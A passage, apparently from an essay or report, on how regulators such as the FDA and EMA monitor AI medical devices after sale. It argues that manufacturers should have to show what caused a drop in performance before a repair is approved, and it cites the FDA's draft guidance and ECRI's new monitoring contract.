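According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, under the draft, manufacturers should also generally have a plan to monitor a device's performance and respond to changes after it goes on sale. These recommendations are not binding. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

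Under the draft's recommendations on data and validation, a manufacturer need not establish what caused a difference between sites. The FDA came a little closer in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which concerns how devices perform in real use. It noted that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It listed clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure among the possible influences on performance. It asked how patterns of use affect performance and how people detect and respond to a decline, but not how they determine which influence caused it.

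That document was a request for information and proposed no policy. An FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices (2026) also invites comments on monitoring after sale.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance, and they criticise the FDA's guiding principles on similar grounds. A regulator that monitored only the radiotherapy model's AUROC would have seen it rise.

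Regulators can restrict or withdraw a failing device without knowing why its performance dropped, just as the University of Michigan Hospital could switch off its sepsis alert in April 2020. But before they approve a repair, the manufacturer should have to show evidence of what went wrong. At hospital H, for example, recalibration would have reproduced the pathologists' mistakes.

Monitoring of AI devices in American hospitals is still at an early stage. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how these devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating the devices. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised buyers to decide how they would notice a failure and who would have authority to switch the device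 off.
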